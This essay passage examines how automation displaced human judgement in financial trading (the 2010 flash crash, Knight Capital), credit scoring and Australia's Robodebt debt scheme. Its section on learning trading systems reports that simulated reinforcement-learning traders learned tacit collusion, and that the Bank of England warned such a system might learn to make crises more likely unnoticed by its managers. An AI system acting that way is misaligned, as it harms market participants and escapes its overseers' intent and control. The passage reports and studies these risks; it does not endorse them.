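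An algorithm that sells a fixed share of trading volume can sell faster as the market falls. If the market trades 20,000 contracts a minute and the algorithm's share is 9%, it sells 1,800 a minute and takes about 42 minutes to sell 75,000. If frightened traders push volume up to 100,000 a minute, it sells 9,000 a minute and finishes in just over eight minutes. The extra volume doesn't have to come from people who want to own the contracts.

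That is roughly what happened after the sale began at 2:32 p.m. in New York. High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. They also traded rapidly among themselves, and in one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. All this trading counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Meanwhile, according to Berman, the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some five minutes later.

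At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, as it was programmed to do when filling the waiting orders would have moved the price more than six index points in one jump. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange filled none until an auction had set a new price. The price steadied and then rose. People had chosen the threshold beforehand, so nobody had to decide that day whether to pause trading. Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, so the pause presumably worked by giving other programs time to submit buy orders.

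Many individual shares fell furthest after the E-mini had begun to recover. Trading firms told the SEC that their systems had hit internal limits and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Many reduced their trading or stopped. Procter & Gamble fell by 36% at its lowest, and Berman was struck that a minute earlier buyers across the whole market could not come up with about $25 million to buy it at a 23% discount. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

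After the close, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, cancelled the trades that were more than 60% away from the earlier price. This was the most sweeping human override of the day, but officials chose the 60% threshold only after trading was over, so nobody deciding whether to buy during the fall could have known it. An investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price took the loss, but would have got the shares back if the sale had been at 61% below.

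### Who or what caused it

Kirilenko and his colleagues compared every E-mini trade on 6 May with those of the three days before, second by second. High-frequency traders' buying and selling was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as before, but slower market makers' behaviour changed. High-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose, often by taking the last contracts on offer at the old price. They and the market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and his colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In a later summary on an LSE blog, they stressed that these firms are not simply electronic versions of traditional market makers.

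The seller, Waddell & Reed, argued that its sale made up only about 1% of the day's volume and did not disrupt the market, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. But the day's volume includes the frantic trading during the crash, so waiting buy orders are a better comparison. By mid-afternoon, those totaled fewer than 50,000 contracts.

The data firm Nanex argued that the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers, and never sold at the prices buyers were already bidding. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined the seller's trades and found that about half its orders were posted offers and half were sales at buyers' bids. They thought the trouble worsened when traders stopped keeping the E-mini's price in line with that of a fund that tracks the same index. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara found signs that market makers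 were losing money to better-informed traders hours before the crash, which would have given the market makers a reason to withdraw.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, in order to push prices down. He pleaded guilty the next year. According to the CFTC, he switched off the program that placed most of these orders a few minutes before the lowest point of the May 2010 flash crash. The program may have discouraged buyers, but it cannot have caused the final plunge.

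Most of these explanations are compatible. A large sale with no price limit reached a market that was already short of buyers, and fast traders resold what they bought instead of holding it. Berman rejected both the view that high-frequency firms directly caused the crash and the view that they steady prices. The seller had the right to cancel its order at any time, but the algorithm kept selling after 2:45 and finished at about 2:51.

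### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made share trades that nobody had requested, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

Knight's order router split each customer order, called a parent, into smaller child orders for different exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had counted the shares already traded so that it could stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, and reused the flag that had once switched Power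 Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code to them.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag switched on Power Peg on that server. Power Peg had no counter to stop it, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold short.

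| When | How someone could have prevented or stopped it |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Delete Power Peg when Knight stopped using it |
| 2005 | Test it after moving the counter |
| From 27 July 2012 | Have a second technician check all eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 a.m. | Read one of 97 automated e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 1 August, from 9:30 a.m. | Disconnect the router from the market |

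The e-mails went to a group of Knight's staff in real time, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people did not usually read them. They were the last chance to prevent any loss. Once trading opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit was not connected to the router and did not appear on the monitoring screen. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing position was coming from.

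Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average. Its staff had the causal power that Gaube and colleagues require of an overseer, but they did not understand what was happening soon enough to use it. Knight asked the authorities to cancel the trades, but the exchange cancelled only those in six stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%.

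### Limits on prices, orders and exposure

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC had proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. It requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that look mistaken in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate that, because of a drafting error, confirmed only that the firm had "processes" for complying. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the rule. The rule drew a reasonably clear line, and an automatic block tied to the $2 million limit might have kept the loss small. But in its compliance reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing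 controls and never considered what would happen if the router failed.

Regulators also limited how far prices can move. Two weeks after the flash crash, Schapiro (2010), then the SEC's chairman, told senators that exchanges were preparing to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. The first version of the rule paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, exchanges have instead refused trades outside a band around each share's recent average price, usually 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 such pauses in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. Many traders could not work out what a fund was worth while some of the shares it held were not trading, so the pauses probably added to the disorder.

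US stock markets have had a market-wide trading halt since 1988, introduced in response to the crash of the year before. At first, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell by 250 points, which was then about 12%. Regulators later raised the first threshold to 350 points, but share prices had risen much faster, so the Dow had fallen by only about 4.5% when the halt first took effect in October 1997. In 1998 they switched to percentages, with the first threshold at 10%. The largest fall in the flash crash of 6 May 2010 was just over 9%, so the halt did not take effect that day. Since 2013 the thresholds have been falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, and a 7% fall stopped trading four times in March 2020.

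The European Union's MiFID II directive, which took effect in 2018, regulates the firms as well as the market. Article 17 requires a firm that trades by algorithm to test its systems, set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders and plan for failures. The firm must also tell regulators that it uses algorithms, and if it acts as a market maker, it must keep quoting prices for most of the trading day. Detailed rules under the directive require the firm to have staff monitor trading in real time and to maintain a "kill functionality" that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

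None of these rules defines human control. MiFID II comes closest by defining algorithmic trading as trading with "limited or no human intervention", but it uses the phrase to decide which firms the rules cover and doesn't set a minimum level of intervention. A firm may let software choose every order as long as the orders stay within the firm's limits and someone can switch the software off. The rules don't specify when that person must act or how much they must understand. This approach is a sensible way to keep markets orderly, but it doesn't preserve human judgement about individual trades, and regulators don't appear to have wanted it to.

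An error at Citigroup in May 2022 shows how limits and people can work together. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally entered an order for $444 billion. He dismissed a pop-up containing hundreds of warnings, which he could do without reading them all. Automatic limits blocked most of the order, $255 billion, but the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that began selling. The trader was able to stop it because, unlike Knight's staff, he could tell which order to cancel. By then it had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

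### Trading systems that learn

The seller on 6 May 2010 chose the 9% rule, and programmers wrote Power Peg line by line. But with reinforcement learning, a form of AI that learns by trial and error, a person chooses the goal, usually profit, and the system finds its own rule for reaching it. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, tested such systems in a simulated market. Several programs with inside knowledge of an asset's value traded for profit without communicating. They learned to trade less aggressively than competitors normally would, and all of them earned more as a result.

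The programs reached this outcome in two ways. In some markets, each learned that if it traded aggressively, the others would retaliate. In other markets, each lost money through bad luck when it traded aggressively and so stopped doing it, which the economists call "artificial stupidity". The programs were simple and the market was artificial, so the result does not show that real trading systems collude. It still poses a problem for competition law, which usually depends on finding an agreement between people, because nobody here had agreed to anything or intended the outcome.

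The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that a trading system might learn that it earns more in a crisis and act to make one more likely, without its managers intending or knowing it. The committee cited no known case. In a survey of British financial firms that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. That figure covers everything from fraud checks to customer service, so it is weak evidence about trading. Nearly half the firms also said they only partly understood the AI they used.

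Other evidence is more reassuring. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve gave language models a laboratory task previously used to study herding among human traders. Each trader receives private information about an asset and can see what others have done. The models relied more on their private information than people had, so they were less likely to follow the crowd into a bubble. However, they could be led to herd when Hansen and Lee told them explicitly how to maximise profit. A firm's instructions may therefore matter as much as its choice of model.

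In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see how AI develops in finance and called on them to run stress tests for a market shock caused by AI. These tests could show whether a firm's staff know when to disconnect a trading system, a decision for which Knight Capital had no procedure.

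## Automated credit scoring

Lenders began handing decisions to formulas in the late 1950s, well before stock exchanges did, and the first formulas were worked out on paper. They produced a credit score, an estimate of how likely someone is to repay. At first the score was only advisory and loan officers could ignore it, so how much power they lost depended on how often they followed it.

### How a score works

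To build a score, a statistician compares past borrowers who repaid with those who defaulted. Suppose 20 people repaid for every one who defaulted among those with no missed payment on record. Among people with a missed payment, only 5 repaid for every one who defaulted, so their odds of repaying are a quarter of the first group's. If 20 points represent a doubling of the odds, a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points, because the odds halve twice. A regression estimates the effects of many characteristics together, which avoids counting the same risk twice when two problems usually occur in the same people.

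The lender then chooses a cut-off. If it earns $500 from a borrower who repays and loses $5,000 on one who defaults, it breaks even at ten repayers for each defaulter, so it approves applicants whose odds of repaying are better than ten to one. Approval therefore depends on the lender's profits and losses as well as on the applicant, and a manager who moves the cut-off changes thousands of decisions at once.

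In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac, a government-chartered company that buys mortgages from lenders, produced a one-page points table called the Gold Measure Worksheet. Foote, Loewenstein and Willen applied it to three hypothetical loans in *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (2019). The points measure risk, and a loan with 15 or fewer met Freddie Mac's standards. The FICO score in the second row is itself a credit score, calculated from a person's borrowing record, and a higher score means lower risk.

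| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan as a share of the home's value | 90%: 0 | 90%: 0 | 99.5%: +13 |
| FICO score | Over 790: −16 | 640: +17 | Over 790: −16 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5%: +30 | Below 32.6%: 0 | 50.5%: +18 |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3: 0 | 2–3: 0 | 5: −6 |
| Interest rate | Fixed: 0 | Fixed: 0 | Adjustable: +6 |
| **Total** | **14** | **17** | **15** |

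Loan A passes even though debt payments would take more than half the borrower's income. Many loan officers would have rejected it for that reason alone.

### What was left to loan officers

The engineer William Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac founded Fair, Isaac in 1956 and sold their first scorecard to a finance company two years later. Each early scorecard was built for one lender from that lender's records. Staff added up an applicant's points, and an officer could still approve someone who scored below the cut-off, though a manager might ask why.

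The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people find out what credit bureaus had recorded about them and dispute errors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, age and other grounds, and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. These rules made scoring more attractive to lenders, because one accused of bias could point to a formula it applied to everybody.

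In 1989 Fair, Isaac introduced a general-purpose score, now known as the FICO score, which any lender could buy from a credit bureau, so lenders no longer needed their own data to use scoring. But mortgage lenders held back because they doubted that a score designed for unsecured debts would predict default on a loan secured by a house. Their officers, called underwriters, applied fixed limits to measures such as the ratio of debt payments to income, and used their own judgement in marginal cases.

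Software developers first tried to build systems that copied that judgement. According to Foote and colleagues, these systems were fast and consistent but were a dead end, partly because nobody had checked whether the underwriters' reasoning was sound. Mortgage defaults are rare, so few underwriters had seen enough of them to learn which combinations of risks were dangerous. Models estimated from large numbers of past loans did better.

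In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders recommending a basic review for applicants with FICO scores above 660, a more comprehensive one for scores between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one for scores below 620. Fannie Mae, its larger rival, soon recommended the same thresholds. At this stage the score determined how closely an underwriter should review an application, and the underwriter still made the decision. But American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* observed that lenders had no real alternative to adopting scores, because they depended on selling their loans to these two companies.

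By 1997, Freddie Mac had to tell lenders not to base approvals solely on credit scores. *Qualifying for Loan Could Get Bit Easier* (Los Angeles Times, 1997) reported that scores, rare in mortgage lending before 1994, had become the critical factor in many applications within the previous 18 months. Freddie Mac drew a line between using a score and deferring to it only after many lenders were already deferring.

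By then both companies were also distributing software that assessed the whole application: Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector and Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. If Loan Prospector rated a loan "accept", Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis. If it rated the loan "caution" or "refer", the lender had to look more closely before selling it. The Minneapolis Fed expected this to free underwriters to concentrate on borderline cases. But underwriters had little reason to question an acceptance, because the two companies would buy such loans "without recourse", as American Banker put it, meaning the lender would not ordinarily bear the loss if the borrower defaulted.

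By 2002 about two-thirds of American mortgages went through automated systems, according to *Automated Underwriting* (2006). The range of cases left to people kept shrinking. In 2017, for example, Freddie Mac extended its software to borrowers with no credit score, whom lenders had previously assessed by hand (Freddie Mac, 2017).

Lenders never lost formal control. Duke University's (2021) history of mortgage underwriting finds that they still have significant discretion over whom to lend to, but they might struggle to exercise that discretion without software. An executive told National Mortgage News that few good manual underwriters remained after the financial crisis, and many younger underwriters have only worked with automated systems. The hypothetical bank created the same problem by closing its training course.

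### Gains in accuracy and access

The effects of automated scoring are unusually clear at one car-finance company, which adopted it in June 2001. The company lent to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Before the change, staff at its dealerships asked applicants about their income, work and family but did not use credit-bureau data, and every buyer had to pay at least $600 up front. Afterwards, head office set each applicant's minimum down payment according to a score, up to $1,500 for the riskiest.

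*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) compared the year 2000 with the twelve months from July 2001. Profit per loan rose by about $1,000, on an average loan of about $9,000. The share of high-risk applicants who bought a car fell by more than half, and the default rate among those buyers fell from 70% to 62%. Low-risk applicants bought about as often as before, but the company lent them more money for better cars. The comparison has no control group, but adjusting for local unemployment and house prices, if anything, made the gains larger.

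In this case power moved from the dealerships to head office. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2013) found that profits at different dealerships became more alike, possibly because the score replaced local knowledge that had varied in quality. The paper's 2009 draft had found little such convergence, so this result is less certain than the rise in profits. The change is also hard to date exactly, because dealerships were required to use scores starting in late June 2001, but their working practices had begun to change earlier and kept changing afterwards.

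Freddie Mac tested underwriters against its points table more directly. It had bought about 1,000 mortgages under a programme for lower-income borrowers, and its quality checks suggested that many fell short of its standards. Staff scored 700 of them with the table in a few hours, and underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000. Each method passed about half the loans, but often not the same ones. Over the next three years, the loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as the ones they approved, and a report quoted by Foote and colleagues compared the underwriters' ratings to "flipping coins". The foreclosure rate among loans that failed the points table was almost three times that of loans that passed.

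Freddie Mac had software to promote, and the contest covered only loans that an underwriter at the original lender had already approved. The contest shows that a second human check of these loans added almost nothing, but not how well underwriters weed out hopeless applications.

Freddie Mac used the greater accuracy mainly to approve more people. Its 1995 software would have accepted 45% of these loans, with a serious delinquency rate one-fifth of the sample's average. The 2000 version would have accepted 87%, with a rate 0.7 times the average. The underwriters had accepted only 52%, and their rate was higher than that of either version. Applicants with high debt payments gained in particular, because those payments had proved a weak predictor of default once other factors were taken into account (Avery, Bostic and colleagues, *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*,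 1996). Foote and colleagues found that home ownership after 1994 rose most among young people with some college education, whose incomes were low but likely to grow.

Economists disagree about how much automated credit scoring affected the housing market. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom*, a Dallas Fed working paper, estimates that the new lending standards can explain more than half of the growth in American house prices between 1993 and 2002. Foote and colleagues call the effects on the overall mortgage market modest. If the higher estimate is right, two companies changed house prices across the country by improving a formula, without anyone having decided that they should.

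An accurate score can still exclude some groups far more than others. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) confirmed that scores predict repayment. But on a scale where 50 is the median, the average score was 54 for white Americans and 26 for black Americans. Adjusting for age, marital status, estimated income and neighbourhood removed more than half of that gap. The accuracy of scores also depends on the future resembling the past. *When Models Fail* (2025) finds that automated underwriting for car loans performed substantially worse during the COVID-19 pandemic.

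### The cut-off at 620

The 620 threshold is useful for measuring human scrutiny because borrowers at 619 and 621 are practically identical. If their loans turn out differently, lenders must have treated them differently. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) examined more than a million subprime home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. These loans went to riskier borrowers, and lenders had sold them to be bundled into securities for investors, a process called securitization. Among loans for which the borrower had provided little documentation, more than twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but they were 10–25% more likely to default within two years. The average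 default rate was about 5%, so the difference was roughly half a percentage point to one point.

Keys and colleagues inferred that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers with scores above 620, and that lenders screened borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loans. Investors could see a borrower's score but not whether anyone had phoned the borrower's employer. Two further results fit this explanation. The gap in defaults narrowed in New Jersey and Georgia while consumer-protection laws there made such loans harder to securitize, and it returned after the states relaxed those laws. For fully documented loans the comparable cut-off was 600, and they found no significant gap in defaults there, presumably because a careful lender had less left to discover.

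Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, offer a different explanation, in which lenders choose the cut-off themselves. Suppose a thorough check costs $200 and catches half of the borrowers who would default, and each default costs $10,000. The check pays for itself only when the risk of default is above 4%. If that risk is 4.1% at a credit score of 619 and 3.9% at 621, the lender checks only the first group. The default rate is then about 2.1% at 619 and 3.9% at 621, so the safer borrowers default more often even if the lender never sells a loan.

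Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing what share of their loans lenders sold. If lenders made 100 loans at a credit score of 619 and sold 80, and made 200 at 621 and sold 160, the number of securitized loans would double even though a loan at 621 was no easier to sell. Keys and colleagues had data only on securitized loans. Among mortgages of the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps at 620 in the number of loans and in defaults, but no jump in the share that lenders sold.

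Keys and colleagues replied that this wrongly pooled loans sold to the two companies with loans sold to private investors, and that the 620 rule applied only to loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) disputed both points. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) again found that securitization affected lenders' screening, but only for subprime loans with little documentation. The 1995 letters presented 620 as a guide to how closely to review an application, which favours Bubb and Kaufman's account. The evidence from New Jersey and Georgia favours Keys and colleagues, though those states' laws also changed which loans lenders were willing to make.

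Both sides accept that lenders scrutinised applicants less above 620. Keys argues that they scrutinised too little because somebody else would bear the loss, while Bubb and Kaufman argue that they put their effort where it was worth the cost. Both accounts also imply that human checks below 620 prevented some defaults, which seems to conflict with the evidence that underwriters judged loans no better than a coin flip. The reason may be that Freddie Mac's reviewers were rereading files, while a lender could find out more about a new applicant.

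Researchers could therefore use the 620 line to measure a drop in oversight, but only if they had years of repayment records. The line began as a signal to look harder, but after the financial crisis Fannie Mae made it the minimum score for loans that went through its software. Fannie Mae dropped that minimum in November 2025, as Erdmann noted in *Credit Access at Fannie & Freddie*, in favour of the software's own assessment of risk.

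### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee confirm every refusal. A credit bureau could argue more simply that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders.

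A woman who was refused a loan because of her credit score asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to disclose the weights, which it called a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, an applicant might not be able to get an explanation from anyone. The bureau would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

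The Court looked at effective control, since the bank's staff were formally free to ignore the score. It set no threshold for "strongly", but relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal of a consumer loan in almost all cases.

A high refusal rate alone is weak evidence that the score decided the outcome, because people with poor scores often have other problems that could lead to refusal. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. A court could ask experienced loan officers to decide the same files again with the score hidden. If they refuse 60 of the 97, the score made the difference for the other 37. That is the relevant number, though the court would still have to decide whether it is enough.

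A court could also borrow the method of the 620 studies and compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off. If the bank approves 85% of those just above and 5% of those just below, the score is nearly decisive for people close to the line. This test would miss a bank that has no cut-off but lets the score outweigh everything else. Third, the court could examine whether the bank's officers have the authority, time and information to depart from the score, and how often they have done so. If they never have, the bank would need another way to show that they exercise judgement.

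The test is also hard for the bureau to apply, because the same score may be an automated decision at one bank and only advice at another, and the bureau can't see how each bank uses it. SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. If Dun & Bradstreet claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator,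 which then decides how much she may see.

A points table makes such an explanation easy. The borrower in Loan B scored 17 and needed 15 or fewer. Five months of savings instead of two or three would have lowered the score by 6 points, to 11. In a machine-learning model, the effect of extra savings may depend on everything else in the file, so the company would have to rerun the model with changed data to measure it.

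### The rules in force and those postponed

Article 22 still permits fully automated lending decisions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. If the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene and can contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Parliament and the member states would have to agree to the change.

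The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers demand an explanation and a human review of a lender's decision if the assessment of their creditworthiness involves any automated processing. This right applies regardless of how strongly the lender draws on a score.

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Providers will have to test and document these systems and design them so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to disregard an output and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Lenders will have to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. These duties were to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. It is unsettled whether a simple points table counts as AI.

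American law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of her right to them. The lender may not just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. If it used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can therefore learn which parts of her record counted against her and dispute any errors, but no federal law entitles her to have a person reconsider the decision. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these disclosure rules, moved to end liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for neutral criteria that exclude some groups more than others.

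## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, using a calculation that it eventually conceded could not prove a debt. Australians call the scheme Robodebt. Its designers removed a particular human check and described the removal in writing beforehand, so the change is easier to date than loan officers' gradual loss of influence to credit scores. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, obtained the designers' emails and briefs. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), gives dates for most of the steps.

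### How the scheme calculated a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight is entitled to full support for it, however well her last job paid. But employers told the tax office only how much they had paid someone in a year and over what period, and they could give the period as the whole year. Robodebt's software divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the figures differed, she had to explain why. If she didn't reply, or confirmed only the annual total, the software treated the average as her real income. It then calculated how much benefit she had to repay and could add a 10% penalty.

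Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and then loses her job. From January to June she earns nothing, reports this truthfully and lawfully claims benefits. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of employment, the software treats her A$26,000 as earnings of A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. Assume for simplicity that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 would then get only A$50, so the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights in which she claimed benefits, or A$5,850 in total. The penalty raises the bill to A$6,435.

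She owes nothing. If her employer had entered the correct dates, the software would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the others, and it would not have calculated a debt.

She needed payslips to disprove the debt. The scheme went back about five years, but the government's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients had moved and never received the letter. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total because it was correct, without being warned how the software would use it. By 27 January 2017, the online scheme had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had covered.

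### The check that officials removed

The Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for welfare policy and law. DHS had compared its records with tax data for years, but only to decide which files to investigate. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the records still did not match, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. Officers sometimes averaged income, but only as a last resort.

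DHS could not investigate most of the differences it found. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces a November 2014 email in which DHS manager Jan Bailey wrote that tax records for the latest year had flagged 260,000 people, while her department had enough staff to review about 30,000. She proposed an automated calculation "without verification from employers", a check that was later dropped. A colleague replied that the savings might approach A$1 billion over four years.

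| Period | What happened when the records differed | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | An officer investigated and could question the employer | About 20,000 files a year |
| From 2015 | Staff handled the case, but averaged tax data could establish a debt if the recipient did not explain the difference | Pilots, then a manual programme |
| From September 2016 | Software handled most of the process online | About 20,000 letters a week |
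| From early 2017 | Many more staff answered enquiries, but averaging continued | About 929,000 reviews by late 2019 |

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates the first pilot to April 2015, while the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts the scheme from July. Either way, the employer check was dropped in 2015, more than a year before the full online launch. A rule requiring a person to handle every case would have permitted the 2015 version, even though that version already raised debts without evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight.

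The same rule would have missed the problem in 2017. The online system worked so badly that DHS had to hire large numbers of temporary staff, which let recipients speak to a person more often. But the scheme still accepted the average as proof of a debt, and the check that used to protect recipients had not returned.

### From officials to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), a Dutch study published more than a decade before these changes, describes three stages in the automation of large public agencies. In a *street-level* bureaucracy, officials deal with people directly and decide their cases, and computers at most store the records. In a *screen-level* bureaucracy, officials work through software that does much of the assessment. In a *system-level* bureaucracy, software decides routine cases, and staff design and maintain it,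 help the public use it and deal with objections.

Their main example is Dutch student grants. Officials once had wide discretion and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. In the mid-1960s, they began using computers to store information and print decisions. Each automated step required officials to standardise the steps before it, which reduced their discretion. By the early 1980s, they mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After 1986, clerks typed in students' forms and the computer decided. By the time of the study, students were beginning to enter the data themselves, which made the clerks unnecessary too.

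DHS's old compliance work was close to the street level because officers investigated the files, although a computer picked them. The 2015 version fits the screen level. The online version was designed to reach the system level, but staff repeatedly had to intervene when it failed. The Dutch grants office took about three decades to move through these stages. DHS went from its first pilot to the full online launch in less than a year and a half, without first properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual programme.

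Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this kind of automation. Software is not influenced by seeing an applicant arrive by car, and they thought it could bring an agency's decisions almost perfectly into line with the law. But they warned that discretion would pass to the people who turn statutes into code. A Dutch court had already rejected the way designers translated the rules on students' travel expenses. Robodebt's designers went much further, because their rule replaced the test in the statute. Australia's government also automated its debts without changing the law, whereas new laws had accompanied the automation of student grants and speeding fines in the Netherlands.

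### What officials and ministers knew

DHS staff initially believed that the law allowed averaging and that only departmental policy prevented it. But in November 2014, DSS's in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, because entitlement depended on actual fortnightly income. According to separate policy advice, the resulting debts might be wrong. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, notes that the Royal Commission found no evidence that DSS gave the legal advice to DHS at the time. However, DSS repeatedly told DHS in January and February 2015 that the plan needed new legislation.

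Ministers were also warned, in a brief of 12 February 2015, that the scheme would need a change in the law. On 20 February the Social Services Minister, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop it. By 3 March the departments were stating in their draft for Cabinet that no legislation was necessary. They left out averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the proposal on 25 March.

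To get the necessary law, the government would have had to ask Parliament to change people's entitlements retrospectively, which would have exposed the plan to opponents. The limit here was much clearer than the limit on what Congress can delegate, which American courts have struggled to define. Officials avoided the Australian limit by not mentioning the method that crossed it.

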